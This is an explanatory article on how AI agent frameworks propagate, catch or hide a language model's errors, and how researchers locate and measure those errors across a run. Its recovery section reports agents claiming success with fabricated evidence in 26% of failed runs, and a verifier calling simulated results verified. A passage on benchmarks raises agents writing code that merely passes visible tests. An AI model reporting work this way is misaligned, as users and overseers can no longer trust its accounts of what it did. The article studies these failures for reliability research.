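# How agent frameworks pass on or correct the errors of the underlying model

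## What an agent framework does with a model's output

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. This program, the agent framework, assembles the model's input text, finds any requests for action in the text the model produces, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model. Papers also call the framework a "harness" or a "scaffold". Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, and so do agents that browse websites, query databases or book travel.

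A base-model error is a wrong output from the model itself, before the framework acts on it. When a model only answers questions, a person reads the output and may notice the error. In an agent, the output usually goes first to software, which may execute it. The effect of the error depends on the framework as much as on the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, states that "the model never runs anything on its own", so a base-model error can affect things outside the conversation only through code that somebody wrote.

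### The loop and its layers

The framework sends the model a prompt. The model reasons about it and then either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, a structured request to run something outside the model, such as a search, a shell command or a file edit. The framework runs the call and returns the result, called the observation, to the model. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the framework reaches a limit. Each round of reasoning, action and observation is called a step, and the full record of a run's steps is its trajectory.

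Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the cycle formally. At step *t* the agent collects an observation oₜ from its environment Eₜ and retrieves what is relevant from its memory Mₜ. The model proposes an action on that basis, and the framework validates the proposal, which yields the action aₜ that it will actually run. With T for the set of tools, two updates follow:

Eₜ₊₁ = Exec(Eₜ, T, aₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = Update(Mₜ, oₜ, aₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

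A wrong action that passes validation changes both the environment the agent is working in and the memory that shapes its next step.

Some working frameworks depart from this scheme. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding frameworks and finds that seven use the plain reason-act-observe cycle as their main loop. Agentless runs a fixed pipeline of ten stages with no feedback between them. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model only writes edits. Moatless Tools explores a tree of alternative actions and scores them.

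What these programs have in common is easier to see by responsibility. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, treat an agent as a model plus a framework, and divide the framework into six layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns terminal output, web pages, file changes and other signals into something the model can use |
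| Context manager | Selects, orders and compresses what goes into the prompt |
| Control loop | Starts each step, retries, delegates, and decides when to stop |
| Action interface | Maps the model's output to operations such as function calls, shell commands and file edits |
| State and artifact store | Keeps plans, logs, checkpoints and generated files from step to step |
| Verification and governance | Runs tests, enforces permissions, asks for approval, rolls changes back |

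The layers depend on one another. An observation interface that shortens a long log saves space in the prompt, but it may cut the line that would have exposed an error.

### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), written by a contributor to the protocol, considers a tool that books flights. Suppose it is August 2025 and the user wants to leave on 12 December.

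The prompt contains the tool's schema, a description of its name, its arguments and the format each argument must have. The model writes a request that names the tool `book_flight` and gives the departure date as `12/12/2024`, which has the wrong year. fredericbarthelet reports that Cursor, an AI code editor, typically gets the year wrong when a user gives only a day and a month.

A parser then turns the model's text into a tool name and a set of arguments. Some frameworks receive the request from the model's provider as a ready-made structure, while others search the raw text for a pattern. (A parser can also garble a request that the model got right.)

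The framework then validates the arguments against the schema. The schema requires a date in the form dd/mm/yyyy, which `12/12/2024` has. A schema of this kind can't also require the date to be in the future.

The tool's code therefore runs. This tool happens to have a further check that compares the date with today's, so it rejects the booking. Without that check, it would have booked the wrong year.

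The designer can have the tool's server return the rejection as a protocol error or as an ordinary tool result. A protocol error goes to the application, so the model never receives the reason the call failed. fredericbarthelet describes Cursor repeating the same request three times in this situation. With an ordinary tool result, the model receives a message that dates must be in the future and that today is 08/08/2025, and it then sends `12/12/2025`.

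Finally, the framework builds the next prompt. Codex appends the tool call and its output to the conversation and sends all of it to the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a similar arrangement, in which each result includes the identifier of the request it answers and, if something went wrong, an `is_error` flag.

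fredericbarthelet offers the booking as an illustration and gives no success rates for the two designs. The mechanism hardly needs them, though. A model cannot use a message that it never receives.

### The errors a model brings

The past date is a wrong argument. Other base-model errors enter the loop at the same point:

- False fact: the model states that a library supports a setting which its developers removed years ago.
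- Unverified assumption: the shell reports `sudo: not found`, and the agent concludes that it lacks permission to create a directory.
- Wrong argument: the model requests a flight for last year.
- Bad plan: the model schedules a database migration first and the backup second.
- Misread output: a test program reports that it ran no tests, and the model takes this to mean that all tests passed.
- Faulty code: the model writes a loop that skips the last row of a table.

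The `sudo` case is a real example from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents at the command line. The message meant only that the program `sudo` was missing. The agent then built the directory in the wrong place and set all its access rules there correctly. This could also be called a misread output, since the categories overlap. For a framework, the category matters less than whether the error produces any sign. An argument of the wrong type is rejected at once, but a false fact inside a well-formed request goes unnoticed. An error that produces no message or other visible sign when it happens is called a silent error.

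### Four fates of an error

A framework can pass a base-model error on, catch it, add an error of its own, or hide one.

By default, an agent framework passes on the model's errors. Parsers and schemas check form, so a request with the right form and the wrong content runs as written. Guo and colleagues stress that a proposed action is not yet an executed one. The framework could therefore check the content before running the request, which makes running it unchecked a design decision.

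Aider is a simple example of a framework that catches errors. After the model writes an edit, Aider runs the project's tests and a linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes in code without executing it. If either fails, Aider sends the error output back to the model and asks for another attempt, up to a set number of rounds. This works only if a check detects the error and its result reaches the model. The flight tool always had the check, but the protocol error kept the result from reaching the model.

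A framework adds an error when it spoils a correct result from the model. This is more likely in long runs, because the framework must shorten any conversation that outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Terminus-2, a framework for testing models in a terminal, replaces part of the history with a summary. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, one model call writes the summary, a second uses only the summary to generate questions about missing information, and a third answers them from the full history. If summarising fails, the run continues with little more than the instructions, the task and the current state of the terminal, so the agent may lose information it had correctly established earlier.

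Hiding an error is the least obvious of the four. In one version of Agentless, the model edits files through a tool that gives every call the same reply, "File is successfully edited", whatever the model sent. The framework collects the edits and applies them afterwards. This is a convenient way to get edits in a tidy format, but as Rombaut points out, the model never sees the state of the file, so it cannot notice an edit that did not fit. A tool's author can also hide an error by accident. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* warns developers never to return an error message as ordinary text, because without the error flag the message looks like the tool's answer.

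When a tool built with the Model Context Protocol's Python library crashes unexpectedly, the model receives only a notice that the call failed, while the full details go to the server's log. The library is designed to withhold these details from the model because they might expose the server's internals. Somebody who reads the log can repair the tool, but the agent has very little information about the error during its run.

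### How an error survives

An error that nobody catches needs something to carry it from one step to the next, and there are two carriers.

One way an agent framework passes on the model's errors is by resending the conversation history with each new prompt. A false statement from step 2 is still in the prompt at step 20, along with everything the model has since based on it. Models also tend to make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, which researchers call self-conditioning. Summarizing the history doesn't reliably help, because a summary can keep a mistaken belief and drop the evidence against it.

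The other carrier of errors is whatever the agent has changed, such as files, database records, settings or messages already sent. These changes outlast the conversation. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, and that its closing message does little more than signal the end of the turn. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) separates the two carriers with a benchmark that gives a coding agent 20 requests in a row on the same code and starts a new conversation for each, so an error made on one request can reach the next only through the files.

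Both carriers appear in a run that Zhao and colleagues describe, which used the Terminus-2 framework with OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the program Git. Terminus-2 gives the model a single tool, a terminal session that it sends keystrokes to. At step 2, the agent sent a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, the shell command for changing directory. The command printed nothing, and the terminal stayed in a folder called `/app`.

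`cd` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent assumed it had worked. But a command like this one can go wrong without an error message. If the search finds nothing, the next part of the command turns the empty result into `.`, the current directory, and `cd .` succeeds without changing the directory. At step 6 the agent set up a Git branch, again with no visible output. Git normally prints an error outside a repository, so the missing output suggests that a message was lost somewhere between the command and the model. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote every page of the site into `/app` without an error message. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished work for saving with `git add -A`, and Git reported that this was not a Git repository.

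Nothing in those 21 steps was malformed. The framework delivered each keystroke faithfully and passed the error on each time. The mistaken belief about the agent's location stayed in the history, and the folder filled up with pages in the wrong place. A framework that reported the current directory after every command would have shown the model the evidence at step 2. Other designs would have treated the same keystrokes differently. For example, mini-swe-agent runs each command in a fresh shell, so even a successful `cd` has no effect on the next command.

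### Errors, failures and scores

An error is a wrong step, and a failure is a run that ends without completing its task. Many errors don't lead to failure. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, meaning they reached the correct result after making it. In a failed run, the first error is the earliest wrong step, and the decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the outcome. These can be different steps, since an agent may correct an early error and fail because of a later one. In the website run, the decisive error is the `cd` at step 2.

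Most benchmarks only record failures. Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks behind the website run, passes a run if the final state of the system passes a series of tests, and gives no credit for intermediate steps. The tests that grade an agent's code are often hidden from it. For each request in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, certain tests must fail before the agent's change and pass after it, the existing tests must keep passing, and the agent isn't told the result. An agent that could read the tests might write code that does little more than pass them, and a framework that gave it the results would be using the benchmark's own grading to catch errors.

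The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Evaluators estimate it by running the same task several times. An agent that succeeds in two of eight independent attempts has an estimated pass@1 of 0.25 on that task, and the average over all tasks gives the benchmark result. Pass@1 is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to give an agent a single unsupervised attempt at a job, but it is much less useful for deciding what to repair. An agent that makes few errors and recovers from none can have the same pass@1 as one that makes many and recovers from most, and evaluators can distinguish the two only by examining their trajectories.

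## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Someone has to read the trajectory of a failed run and judge each step to find the one to repair, because a pass rate doesn't identify it. Which step they choose depends on what they count as a wrong step.

### When a step is wrong

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, call a step an error if it meets three conditions:

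- It is a decision that the agent commits to, in its reasoning or in its action. Merely reading a file doesn't count.
- It is wrong on the evidence that the agent had at that point.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Observations are never errors under this rule, since the environment, not the agent, produces them. The third condition is less strict than it sounds, because a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

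The second condition rules out judging a step by what became known only later. If a documentation page gives the wrong port number and the agent uses it with no reason to doubt the page, the connection fails, but the step was not an error. The agent that took `sudo: not found` for a lack of permission did make an error, because it misread a message it already had.

Many wrong steps are consequences of an earlier one. In the website run, correcting any one of the misplaced pages would not have helped, because the error was in the earlier `cd`. The command that finally produced an error message, `git add -A`, was correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses where a failure was detected with what caused it, and recommends going back to the earliest failure for which the trajectory gives evidence. Rahman and colleagues found that about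 84% of failed runs on terminal and software tasks ended on a step that looked correct by itself, so the end of a run often doesn't help locate the error.

An error can also pass from one agent to another in an instruction. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding root errors in long runs, treats the instruction as the root if it already contains the error and the recipient just carries it out. The recipient's step is the root only if it introduces an error that the instruction did not contain.

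### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues, whose study supplied the website and `sudo` examples, mark two more points in each failed run besides the decisive error. The point of no recovery is the step after which the agent never gets back on course. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something has gone wrong. Two intervals follow from these:

fix window = point of no recovery − decisive error

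observability lag = first visible sign − point of no recovery

In the website run, the three points are steps 2, 6 and 23, which gives a fix window of 4 steps and a lag of 17. The lag can be negative because a warning may appear while the agent can still recover. "No recovery" describes only what happened in the run, and another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

The study began with 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench. Zhao and colleagues kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from every combination of seven models and three frameworks (mini-swe-agent, OpenHands and Terminus-2). This left 1,794 complete runs, 610 successful and 1,184 failed, with more than 63,000 steps in total. These do not include runs that timed out or crashed. The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact shares may not hold for current models.

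Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run against its full trajectory and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.83 for the cause of the decisive error and at least 0.94 for the three points. But both people started from the same draft, which probably raised their agreement.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

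The median fix window, the number of steps an agent has to correct itself, was one step, even though the first two medians are five steps apart. The windows varied widely, with 39% of decisive errors leaving no step for recovery and 239 runs staying recoverable for more than ten steps. The study's figure of about ten steps between the decisive error and the first sign of it is also a difference between medians, and it leaves out runs that never showed a sign. Still, a framework that waits for an error message before checking will often check too late.

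*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failed agent runs, finds that decisive errors cluster in the first steps of hand-designed systems, where the initial plan guides the rest of the run. In teams of agents that a program assembles for each task, these errors are spread over the whole run.

### Root causes and symptoms

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors of the 1,184 failed runs by what triggered them:

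| Category | Cause of the decisive error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the field, tool or interface | 24.0% |
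| | Sound strategy, poor execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In the first category, the agent had access to information that would have prevented the error. This was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and framework, with shares from 44% to 80%. It includes cases where the agent had not seen the information but could have looked it up. In the website run, for example, the `cd` printed nothing to show that it had failed, but the agent could have found this out with one more command.

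Rahman and colleagues got different results by counting every error in a run, not only the decisive one. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software, and 102 on analyses of biological data. People marked the first error in each run. For the terminal and software runs, language models then sorted all 6,967 errors into families and judged whether each was a root error or a consequence. Two such models agreed moderately well on the family (kappa 0.66) and on whether an error was a root or a consequence (0.64), but poorly on the exact type (0.30), so only the broad results deserve much trust.

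Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all errors. Only 35% of them were root errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors, so a faulty action is usually the result of an earlier mistake. Among first errors, reasoning and planning accounted for 46% and actions for 24%. A framework that rejects or repairs bad commands deals with the most common kind of error, but it may not correct the false belief that caused them. The share of root errors also fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, as one error made the next more likely.

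These results are not independent of Zhao and colleagues' results, because both teams took terminal runs from CodeTracer, a published collection of trajectories, and several of the models are the same.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) of Cemri and colleagues, an earlier and widely used scheme, classifies whole runs. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST as having 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST organizes 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks, using labels from a language model.

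A MAST label says what kind of failure occurred, but it does not locate the cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this on 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They had a language model, Anthropic's Claude, read each trajectory in full and trace the failure back to its origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. The model also assigned MAST labels. It gave the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs, and those failures had begun in five different ways:

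- 16 with a wrong decision
- 16 with a fabricated fact or result
- 6 with a corrupted handoff between agents
- 4 with a misread observation
- 2 with a defective task description

A stricter verifier could catch all 44 only if it also checked the source of each fact, to detect fabrications, and compared the task with the user's original request, to detect corrupted handoffs.

The share of failures attributed to each cause depends heavily on how the causes are defined. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sorted 170 failed runs into nine categories. Misinterpreted tool output caused 20.5% of the failures in a simulated retail service and about a third in each of their three other groups of runs. Zhao and colleagues put misread output at 4.4%, and Wang and colleagues put misread or dropped observations at 11%. Both the tasks and the categories differ between these studies. Barke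 and colleagues count any wrong reasoning about a tool's output that leads to a wrong assumption as misinterpretation. That seems to include the `sudo` case, which Zhao and colleagues treat as a false premise.

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found more than sixty named error categories in 27 papers. They merged them into six clusters and concede that another team might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, so it makes little sense to compare percentages from different schemes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises developers to build their first list of categories from their own system's trajectories. This matters because causes vary with the setting. In the retail runs of Barke and colleagues, for example, the most common cause (33.3%) was that the agent lacked complete information about what the user wanted.

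### What happens after the error

Most successful runs also contain errors, as the 71% figure from Zhao and colleagues showed. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents acted on at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

This gap probably overstates how much responsiveness matters. A failed run counts as responsive only if the agent reacted before the point of no recovery, which often came within a step of the decisive error. A successful run has no such point, so the agent had the whole run to react. Recovery is correlated with responding to signals, but the comparison doesn't show how many failed runs a better response would have saved.

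Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly once recovery had become impossible. In 24%, the agent mainly kept repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after recovery had become impossible. Other failed runs repeated the same approach or ran checks that could no longer change the result.

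In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fabricated evidence. Of these fabrications, 84% began at or after the point of no recovery, so they were mostly a response to failure rather than its cause. A final message that reports success is therefore weak evidence that the run succeeded, particularly if the agent struggled for a long time.

Rahman and colleagues measured recovery by whether the run solved its task in the end. Their 2,518 runs divide as follows:

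| | Contains an identifiable first error | No identifiable first error |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 |

Agents thus recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a first error. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never acknowledged in its reasoning that anything had gone wrong. Agents that did notice had usually seen an error message first, and they caught the error unprompted in only about one run in seven. As the bottom right cell shows, 43% of failed runs had no single first error, and the failure built up gradually.

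The two largest groups of runs involved software agents and agents working in a terminal, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use. Software agents overlooked their first error in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. Terminal agents usually noticed the error but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software projects often have tests, so a failing test exposes an error the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks provide less feedback, so an agent that knows something is wrong may be unable to find out what.

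Within each group, agents that noticed an error and agents that didn't recovered at rates within two percentage points of each other. Pooling the groups makes noticing look harmful only because most of it happened on terminal tasks, where few agents recovered anyway. This fits the finding that many failed agents spend their last steps repairing the wrong problem, since they know something is wrong but have misdiagnosed it.

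Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback, not on the framework. Their data can't fully separate the effects of task and framework, because the frameworks ran on different sets of tasks. The framework also controls how much of the environment's feedback reaches the model. For example, a failing test doesn't help an agent if the framework discards the test's output.

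Sometimes feedback reaches the model but changes nothing. In the 95 runs of Wang and colleagues, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs and did not act on it in 60 (88%). In 41 of the 60, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

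In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem. No response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

A language model annotated the trajectories, and Wang and colleagues had no people repeat its work, although each label points to a specific place in the trajectory that a reader can check. The sample also contains only failed runs, so the study cannot show how often agents in successful runs ignore contrary evidence. If an agent had completely removed its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out, which partly explains the absence of effective responses.

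### First, decisive or responsible

The best-known labels for this kind of work come from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts named the decisive step in each run and the agent responsible for it. The definition is counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps accordingly so that they are correct too. Call the result τ′. The error is decisive if

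Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts, and the agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

Read literally, this definition can label an error "decisive" even if the agents recovered from it. If correcting an error also makes all the later steps correct, then fixing almost any error turns failure into success, and the earliest one counts as decisive. Barke and colleagues describe such a case from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The orchestrator got past the step that Who&When marks by switching from the web agent to the file agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Barke and colleagues therefore look for the first error from which the run does not recover.

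Wang and colleagues compared the step they identified as the origin of the error with the step labelled in Who&When for 88 runs. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the origin was earlier, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and an agent merely acted on it at the labelled step. In the other 11, the origin was later, mostly because the labelled error was real but the agents had repaired it.

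The responsible agent can be even harder to identify. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so both were at fault. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of these contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors, and seven had no clear error at the labelled step.

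Sometimes a component other than an agent is responsible for the failure. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the framework then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so the finding does not depend on their annotator. The labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25 runs. That agent may well have made an error earlier, but labels that can only name agents cannot record that the framework supplied the answer.

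Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty when they don't have to reach a consensus. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), In, Kim and colleagues had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The researchers suggest ranking the steps by number of votes and repairing the unanimous ones first.

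Which step to look for depends on what the reader wants to do with it:

| Purpose | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Decide where a new check would catch errors soonest | The first error, over many runs |
| Repair a particular failure | The decisive error, leaving out errors that the agent repaired |
| Decide when to stop or restart a run | The point of no recovery |
| Decide which component to change | The responsible component, with the framework among the candidates |

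A developer can test whether the suspected step caused a particular failure. The method of Ma and colleagues keeps the run up to that step, edits the plan or instruction there, and lets the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, that supports the suspicion; if it fails even though the agents followed the edit faithfully, the suspicion was wrong. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of the failed runs from one set of tasks and 28% from another into successes, and it supported or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspicions. Since agents vary from one attempt to the next, a developer should also rerun from the same step without the edit to see how often the run succeeds by chance.

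Ma and colleagues also found that any one of several edits could make the same failed run succeed. A failed run may therefore have more than one decisive step, and a developer can fix whichever is easiest.

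## Estimating how errors accumulate over a run

To decide how long a task to give an agent, a developer needs an estimate of how often runs of that length will go wrong. The usual starting point is a run of N necessary steps, each correct with probability p:

P(all steps correct) = pᴺ

At p = 0.99, this falls below one half at 69 steps. The same arithmetic applies when a coding agent handles a series of requests on one codebase, with a request in place of a step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H that an agent can complete with probability s:

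H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles H from about 69 steps to about 138. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks feasible.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and doesn't depend on earlier steps, and that a single error ruins the run. The last assumption is routinely false, since most successful runs contain an error that the agent recovered from.

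Failures that have another cause can also be mistaken for compounding errors. Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained small models on logic puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. Their best model solved the puzzle with one disk but failed with two or more. Two disks take only three moves, too few for a small error rate to compound into certain failure, so the model had not learned the puzzle. A test with only ten disks might not have revealed this, because ten disks take 1,023 moves, and even a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish only 36% of the time.

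### A clean run and a correct ending

Papers use "success" to mean either a clean run, in which the agent makes no errors, or a run with a correct ending, in which the final result is right whether or not the agent made errors on the way.

Let εᵢ be the probability of an error at step i, given that every earlier step was correct. Then

P(clean run) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_N)

This formula is exact and doesn't require the steps to be independent. It doesn't include the error rate after an earlier error, because a run with one error is no longer clean, whatever happens next. If one error makes later errors more likely, that lowers the chance of recovery but doesn't change the chance of a clean run.

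In *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), models that solved puzzles by writing out the state after each move made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. If the 3.1% rate also holds when all earlier steps were correct, the probability of a 20-step run without errors is 0.969²⁰, or about 0.53. Together, the two rates imply an overall error rate of 3.3%. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the probability would be about 0.51.

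Dependence bunches the errors into fewer runs, so more runs have none. The effect grows with the strength of the dependence. If errors were 12 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, with the same overall rate of 3.3%, the chance of a run with no errors would rise to 0.61.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue instead that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than pᴺ. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to complete them. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If long tasks are treated as four times the length, it should complete 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it completed only 22.2%. They attribute the gap to agents persisting in an error once they have made it.

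Persistence alone can't produce such a gap. If a run is free of errors at its halfway point and the error rate after a clean history stays the same, the second half is like a new run. The chance of a correct ending over double the length is therefore at least p², where p is the chance over the single length. Runs that carry an error past the halfway point and then recover can only add to this. Success can fall below p² if the clean-history error rate rises during the run, if longer tasks are harder per step, or if short runs end before an existing error does any damage.

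There is some evidence that the error rate rises during a run. Guo and colleagues fit GPT-4o's results on their puzzles with an error rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. At those rates, the chance of a run with no errors falls below 50% after about 22 steps, compared with about 34 at a constant 2%. However, they inferred the rates from the overall accuracy curve and did not measure how often the model made an error when all earlier steps were correct.

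The results of Khanal and colleagues don't show a consistent gap either. When their method is applied to all ten models, with medium tasks counted as twice the length of short ones, six models fall short of the prediction on medium tasks but eight exceed it on long tasks. The length multipliers are also doubtful, because some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25.

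GLM-4.5 Air ended 25% of the longest tasks before completing the first subtask, compared with 1% of the short ones. This could equally be because the longest tasks have harder beginnings.

### What recovery changes

A correct ending depends on three rates, which Wang and colleagues combine in a simple model. At each step, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed, and it moves between these states with fixed probabilities:

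| Current state | Next: clean | Next: contaminated | Next: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the rate of new errors, r the rate of recovery, and b the rate at which an existing error becomes fatal. Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 and compare a model without recovery (r = 0) to one with a recovery rate of 0.25. Starting from a clean state, the model gives these results:

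| Steps | Recovery rate r | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 54.4% | 27.8% | 17.8% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 84.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 58.0% | 5.9% | 36.1% |

If each step has a 3% chance of a new error, the chance of making no error in 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, with or without recovery. With recovery, however, 58.0% of runs end with no uncorrected errors. Without recovery, halving the rate of new errors would raise this share only from 4.8% to 22%.

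The chance that the agent repairs an error before it becomes fatal is r / (r + b), which is 83% when r is 0.25. If errors cause further errors, this would lower r or raise b in the model but leave q unchanged.

Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from agents. The model also assumes that recovery is equally likely no matter how long ago the error occurred. In the terminal runs described in the previous section, the median fix window was one step, so a constant r probably overstates the chance of late recovery.

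### Measuring whether errors follow errors

The stickiness ratio is the error rate just after a wrong step divided by the error rate just after a correct one. It is 2.9 in Guo, Wu and Yiu's puzzles, and between 11 and 14 in TRAVERSE, a set of 2,518 agent runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled.

A ratio doesn't reveal how common errors are. A rise from 1% to 12% gives the same ratio as a rise from 5% to 60%. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, a study of agents in simulated homes and Minecraft, use a difference instead and measure it over several steps. With eₜ equal to 1 if step t is wrong and 0 if it is correct, the error propagation rate at lag k is

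EPRₖ = P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 1) − P(eₜ₊ₖ = 1 | eₜ = 0)

For example, EPR₃ = 0.4 means that an error raises the chance of another error three steps later by 40 percentage points. The two puzzle rates above give an EPR₁ of 0.058. If each step depended only on the one before it, EPR₂ would be 0.058², or about 0.003, so an error would have almost no influence two steps later. An EPR that stays high at long lags suggests that something is carrying the error forward.

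Zeng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it breaks a constraint of the task or departs from a reference solution. Under this definition, an agent that takes a different but valid route could appear to make a long series of errors and have a high propagation rate.

Neither measure shows that one error causes the next. Suppose that agents make errors in 1% of steps on nineteen tasks out of twenty and in 40% of steps on the twentieth, and that steps within a task are independent. Across all tasks, the error rate is 27.4% after a wrong step and 2.2% after a correct one. The stickiness ratio is 12.4, as high as in TRAVERSE, even though no error caused another. The ratio is high because most wrong steps come from the hard task, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong.

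Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes this problem. Wang and colleagues cite such a comparison on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. With the model and task held fixed, an unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point higher chance that the next call was unusual too. This is better evidence that one unusual call causes another, but both might still result from the same mistaken plan.

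### Self-conditioning

Researchers can settle the question of causation by inserting errors deliberately. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word and adds its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

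All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew.

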